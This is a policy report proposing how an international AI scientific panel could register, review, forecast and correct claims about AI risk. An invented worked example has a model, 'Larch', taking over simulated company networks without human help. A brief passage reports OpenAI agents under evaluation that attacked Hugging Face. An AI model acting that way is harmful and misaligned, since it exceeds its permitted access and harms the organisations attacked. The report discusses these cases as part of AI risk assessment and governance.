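*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) tries to combine speed and political support in one organisation. A council of 40 states would oversee 15 to 20 independent experts, and four working groups would report every six months and publish special reports in between. The council could change the annual report's wording by a two-thirds majority (27 states). A single objecting state could only add a footnote, whereas an IPCC delegate can hold up a sentence. But the council would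 also need a two-thirds majority to approve the report, so 14 states could block it. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) points out that IPCC scientists can veto a change that misrepresents the science. The AIGI proposal describes no such veto, so 27 states could in principle remove a correct finding from the report.

Other proposals differ over how much to cover and whose evidence to use. In *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, Mulgan, Malone and colleagues propose an organisation that would keep an incident database and a registry of the AI systems with the largest effects on people. It would publish rolling predictions for the next two to three years and take contributions from thousands of scientists and citizens. It might also draft model laws, but that would move it from assessment into advice, and a government that disliked the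 laws might stop trusting the data.

In *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) prefer a panel that covers only safety and security and protects companies' secrets, so that companies feel comfortable sharing detailed information. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was a co-author. Such a panel might see evidence that nobody else could get, but outsiders could not check its conclusions, and a company that disliked those conclusions could stop sharing information.

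Bommasani proposes that AI researchers use NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that more than 16,000 people attended in 2024, to work out what they agree on. The conference could start cheaply with a standing working group, a special track for papers, and public debates, with surveys before and after to measure whether the arguments changed anyone's mind. Bommasani concedes that NeurIPS depends heavily on the AI industry for funding, and that researchers seeking consensus can play down extreme outcomes. AI researchers also know less than doctors or economists about how AI affects hospitals and jobs.

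Finally, someone has to collect the data. Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* sets out the options:

| Who collects the data | Who analyses it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| UN | UN, for the whole world | Overlooks local conditions |
| UN | UN, country by country | Expensive and hard to coordinate |
| Each country | The country, then the UN | Reports arrive late or use different methods |
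| UN | Each country | No shared evaluation of the risk |

Under the article's proposal, the UN AI Panel would begin with a global assessment and add national ones later. It would use measures that stay comparable from year to year, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a policy had reduced a risk.

### Who would run a combined design

The design below is this report's own. It takes parts from these proposals and from existing panels, platforms and assemblies, and nobody has tested the combination.

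The UN AI Panel would publish the results because governments already recognise it. The UN General Assembly's resolution allows it to write a brief whenever it sees the need. But the resolution also restricts the Panel to existing research and non-military AI, so commissioning new forecasts might exceed its mandate. An independent host would therefore organise the evidence, reviews and forecasts.

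Pouget and colleagues compared three possible hosts for their yearly report. The OECD has long experience of technical reports, but China could hardly join it as an equal. The government AI safety institutes have the most technical knowledge, but few countries have one. The International Science Council, a non-governmental organisation that coordinates scientific bodies worldwide, is more independent and includes more countries, but much of its funding is tied to individual projects. The Council would suit this design best if donors paid into a common pool.

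### A public register of claims

The host would keep a public register of perhaps 200 claims about AI, each precise enough to be proved wrong. Each claim would have its own entry, listing the evidence and who produced it, how confident the reviewers are, and who disagrees and why. The entry would also name an owner, who would have to renew, revise or withdraw the claim by a set expiry date. Otherwise, the website would mark it as expired. A claim about a new model's test score might expire after three months, while a claim about how viruses spread might expire after several years.

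Expiry dates would prevent statements from staying in force after the evidence changes, as can happen between IPCC reports. The record of dissent would replace the UN AI Panel's general disclaimer about "broad consensus". In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) asked the Panel to define consensus and explain how it treats minority positions. A register would require the Panel to do both for every claim.

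Living reviews in medicine are the closest evidence that this could work, and they also show the main drawback, which is the need for permanent staff. Another drawback is that readers can miss how claims fit together when they are listed separately. For example, "AI models can find software flaws" and "hospitals take months to fix software flaws" are more worrying together than apart, so the Panel would still need to write a report each year that connects the claims.

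### Open evidence and reviewers drawn by lot

Anyone could submit evidence, and the host's staff would publish a log of what they did with each submission. The log would make it harder to overlook a correct warning, as the IPCC did with one about its Himalayan glacier claim. Open submission, like the incident databases, would also bring in reports of failures that panel members are unlikely to encounter, but staff would have to sort real reports from fabricated ones.

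Pouget and colleagues suggest that companies could give confidential data to a trusted intermediary, which would combine and anonymise it before publishing anything.

Specialists would then review each claim. The host would build a pool of about 1,000 specialists after checking their identity, competence and interests. For each claim it would draw seven by lot, four from the field in question and three from neighbouring fields. If at least five voted for the claim, the host would mark it "supported" in the register. Otherwise the host would publish it as "contested", so that a minority could not suppress it.

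According to the European Commission's *Article 7 Performance of tasks and preparation of documents*, the Commission consults the chair of the EU's scientific panel and then appoints members to each task, and may name a rapporteur and two contributors. The Commission can pick the people best suited to the task, but its choice can also influence the answer, which selecting members by lottery would prevent.

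None of the proposals above includes a lottery, so the case for one rests mostly on arithmetic. If 10% of the specialists in every field have ties to AI companies, the chance that they make up a majority of seven randomly drawn reviewers is about 0.3%, but it rises to about 13% if 30% have such ties. A lottery therefore prevents anyone from packing a particular review, but it does not correct an unbalanced pool. The host could also adopt the EU panel's rule, reported in Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*, that members may not work for or have a contract with a provider of AI models. Company staff could still answer the reviewers' questions.

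A lottery will sometimes miss the person who knows most about a subject, and two groups of seven may reach different verdicts on the same claim. According to Bommasani, NeurIPS has tested how consistent its peer review is. The host could do the same by sending one claim in ten to two separate groups and publishing how often they disagree.

### Scored forecasts and a citizens' assembly

A claim that something "may" happen can't be proved wrong, so the host would attach to every claim about the future at least one question that can be answered within a year. It would publish the median forecast beside a simple extension of the trend, and score both later. One-year forecasts of AI have been fairly accurate, but longer ones have been far off. A drawback of scoring is that it draws attention to whatever can be settled soon. For the gravest risks, the entry might have to omit a probability, as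 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's September brief on losing control of AI did.

Forecasts do not determine which risks a panel should study first. Tucker and colleagues observe that the Panel's July report gives much more space to catastrophic risks from the most advanced models than to harms from existing systems, and that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the Panel's best-known members. The emphasis may be right, but the Panel did not explain how it chose its topics.

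A citizens' assembly would rank the topics once a year. The host would draw about 150 members by lot from many countries and give them evidence from specialists who disagree. Members would also set thresholds, such as how large a risk justifies an alert, but specialists would choose what to measure. One US executive order, for example, required developers to report safety tests for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Bommasani notes that scientists disagree about whether computing power is a good guide to risk, a question that research can help answer.

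Past assemblies and deliberative polls have produced usable answers about acceptable safeguards, though none has set thresholds for an international scientific panel. Travel and interpretation would make this assembly expensive. With 150 members, it would also leave at least 43 of the UN's 193 member states unrepresented. The host would have to publish the assembly's conclusions under its own name because the Panel may not prescribe policy.

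### Three outputs with different labels

| Output | When it appears | Who checks it | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Within five days | Staff confirm that the evidence is genuine; two of three reviewers on call agree to publish | Early warning, not fully reviewed; expires after 30 days |
| Brief | Within about five weeks | Seven reviewers vote; the company concerned may point out factual mistakes | Reviewed by seven specialists |
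| Annual report | Once a year | Panel members, any qualified expert during a six-week review, and governments | Fully reviewed |

The labels are meant to stop readers from giving a hurried warning the same weight as a settled finding. Each level has a partial precedent, in the EU panel's power to issue alerts, the UN AI Panel's September brief and the two yearly assessments. Morse and colleagues similarly suggest that their working groups' reports appear first as preliminary drafts, which would become final after the expert committee discussed them.

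Journalists and officials drop the labels that show how well specialists have checked a finding when they quote it. Putting the level of checking into the claim's number would help. Claim 17 would be 17-A in an alert, 17-B in a brief and 17-C in the annual report, so anyone who cited the number would also cite the level.

Governments could comment on drafts of the annual report and add signed footnotes, as Morse and colleagues propose, but they could not change the text. This would give them less reason to defend the report.

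### An invented claim, from alert to correction

Suppose a company releases a model called Larch. On 1 March 2027, a security researcher in Nairobi submits records of 20 tests in which Larch tried to take over a simulated company network without human help. It succeeded in 14.

Staff confirm that the records are genuine, and three reviewers vote on 3 March. Two want to publish an alert, while the third wants to wait until someone has repeated the tests. Alert 17-A states that Larch may be able to take over a company network on its own. It adds that the evidence is 20 attempts by one tester, so the true success rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%.

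A government institute then runs the same simulation 100 times, and Larch succeeds 61 times. Seven newly drawn reviewers study both sets of results. The brief appears on 2 April, the day the alert expires, with this entry:

| Field | Claim 17-B |
|---|---|
| Claim | Larch can take over a medium-sized company's network without human help in more than half of attempts |
| Evidence | 20 attempts by an independent tester and 100 by a government institute; none from the developer |
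| Confidence | Medium; five reviewers in favour, two against |
| Minority statement | The simulation copies a published training exercise, so Larch may have memorised the solution. The claim should cover this simulation only. |
| Owner | A named member of the UN AI Panel |
| Expiry date | 2 July 2027 |
| Forecast | 70% chance that Larch succeeds in at least half of the attempts on a new, unpublished network by 30 June |

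The institute uses the minority statement to decide what to test next. Its staff build a new network, test Larch on it and publish the results on 11 June. This time Larch succeeds in only 22 of 100 attempts. On 14 June all seven reviewers approve a correction, and the owner rewrites the claim to say that Larch succeeded in about a fifth of attempts on an unfamiliar network and about three-fifths on one with a published solution. The host sends the correction to every government that received the brief and keeps the old version online. The forecast gets a Brier score of 0.49, which is worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have got.

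The brief overstated Larch's ability for 73 days. The host should record this as an error rather than an ordinary update, because two reviewers had spotted the problem before publication. The register would record both errors and ordinary updates, unlike the IPCC's correction protocol.

The correction might not change what a government should do. If each attempt has an independent 22% chance of success, an attacker who tries five times has about a 71% chance of succeeding at least once. A government that had warned companies in April to strengthen their networks would have little reason to withdraw the advice in June.

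### Where the design would break

Outsiders could test Larch because its developer had released it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were still under evaluation inside the company, so a public register would have contained nothing about them until the companies disclosed the attack. The UN cannot force a company to share evidence, and the EU can demand answers, but they go to regulators. The host could at least publish its questions and note which ones a company has refused to answer. It should then mark the risk as unknown, because if missing evidence lowered the rating, a developer could make its model look safer by not answering.

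A boycott by a major state could deprive the assessment of experts and make that state's officials less likely to use the findings. Pouget and colleagues call the participation of the countries most involved in advanced AI an absolute minimum for any host. The United States has already rejected the UN AI Panel. American scientists could still join a non-governmental pool in a personal capacity, though those who depend on federal funding might refuse. An independent host could therefore keep much of the expertise, but it could not make American officials use the findings. If China left, the pool would lose many of the people best able to test Chinese models and read Chinese incident reports.

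Reviewers could also be overwhelmed. If 200 claims each last six months on average, the host needs 400 reviews a year. With seven reviewers on each, that makes 2,800 individual reviews, or about three for each of the 1,000 specialists. The UN AI Panel's 40 members would have to do 70 each. But the work would not spread evenly. If half the claims concerned cybersecurity and the pool had only 100 cybersecurity specialists, each would have eight reviews a year from their own field alone. The host would have to pay reviewers and cap the number of claims, using the assembly's ranking to decide which to leave out.

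Alerts would often be wrong, even with careful reviewers, if real dangers are rare among the reports that come in. Suppose that the host receives 100 possible warnings a year and that 10 are real:

| Rule for publishing | Real dangers caught | Real dangers missed | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Strict | 7 | 3 | 3 |

Under the lenient rule, half of the alerts are false. The strict rule avoids six false alerts but misses two more real dangers, so the lenient rule is better only if missing a danger is more than three times as bad as a false alert. The assembly should decide in advance how many false alerts are as bad as one missed danger.

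False alerts could do a lot of harm because governments sometimes react drastically. Tucker and colleagues describe a US directive in June 2026 that forced Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days. If a mistaken alert led to a similar order, people who relied on the model would lose it needlessly. After several such mistakes, governments would probably start to ignore alerts, including correct ones.

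### How to measure whether it works

The host should announce its measures before it publishes the first claim, so that it cannot choose the flattering ones later.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Correction rate | Share of claims in which outside auditors find an avoidable error | Vague claims are rarely wrong |
| Delay | Median number of days from evidence becoming public to a change in the register | Staff may handle easy claims first |
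| Forecast score | Average Brier score, compared with the score of the trend | Easy questions give good scores |
| Reviewers without industry ties | Share of votes cast by people with no recent job, contract or shares in an AI company | Ties may be undeclared |
| Use by governments | Number of official decisions that cite a claim | Officials may cite claims to justify decisions they have already made |

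Auditors would have to check a random sample of claims, because a host that counts only the errors it admits can lower its correction rate by admitting fewer. If 10 of the 200 claims contained an avoidable error, a random check of 60 would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one. The benchmark for delay is the UN AI Panel's first brief, which appeared 26 days after the best evidence became public. A host that regularly took two months would be slower than the Panel is now.

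The share of reviewers with industry ties matters less than whether those ties affect the results. The host could recount every vote without these reviewers and publish a list of the claims whose status would change. If almost no claims changed status, there would be little reason to exclude people with useful knowledge.

Use by governments is the hardest to measure, but the second Global Dialogue will offer an early opportunity. It meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation, with Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs. Researchers could check how much of the Panel's work appears in the "common understandings" that governments are supposed to reach. They would learn more by asking officials, before each annual report and again a few months afterwards, what they plan to do, because a change of plans that officials attribute to a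 finding is better evidence of influence than even many citations.
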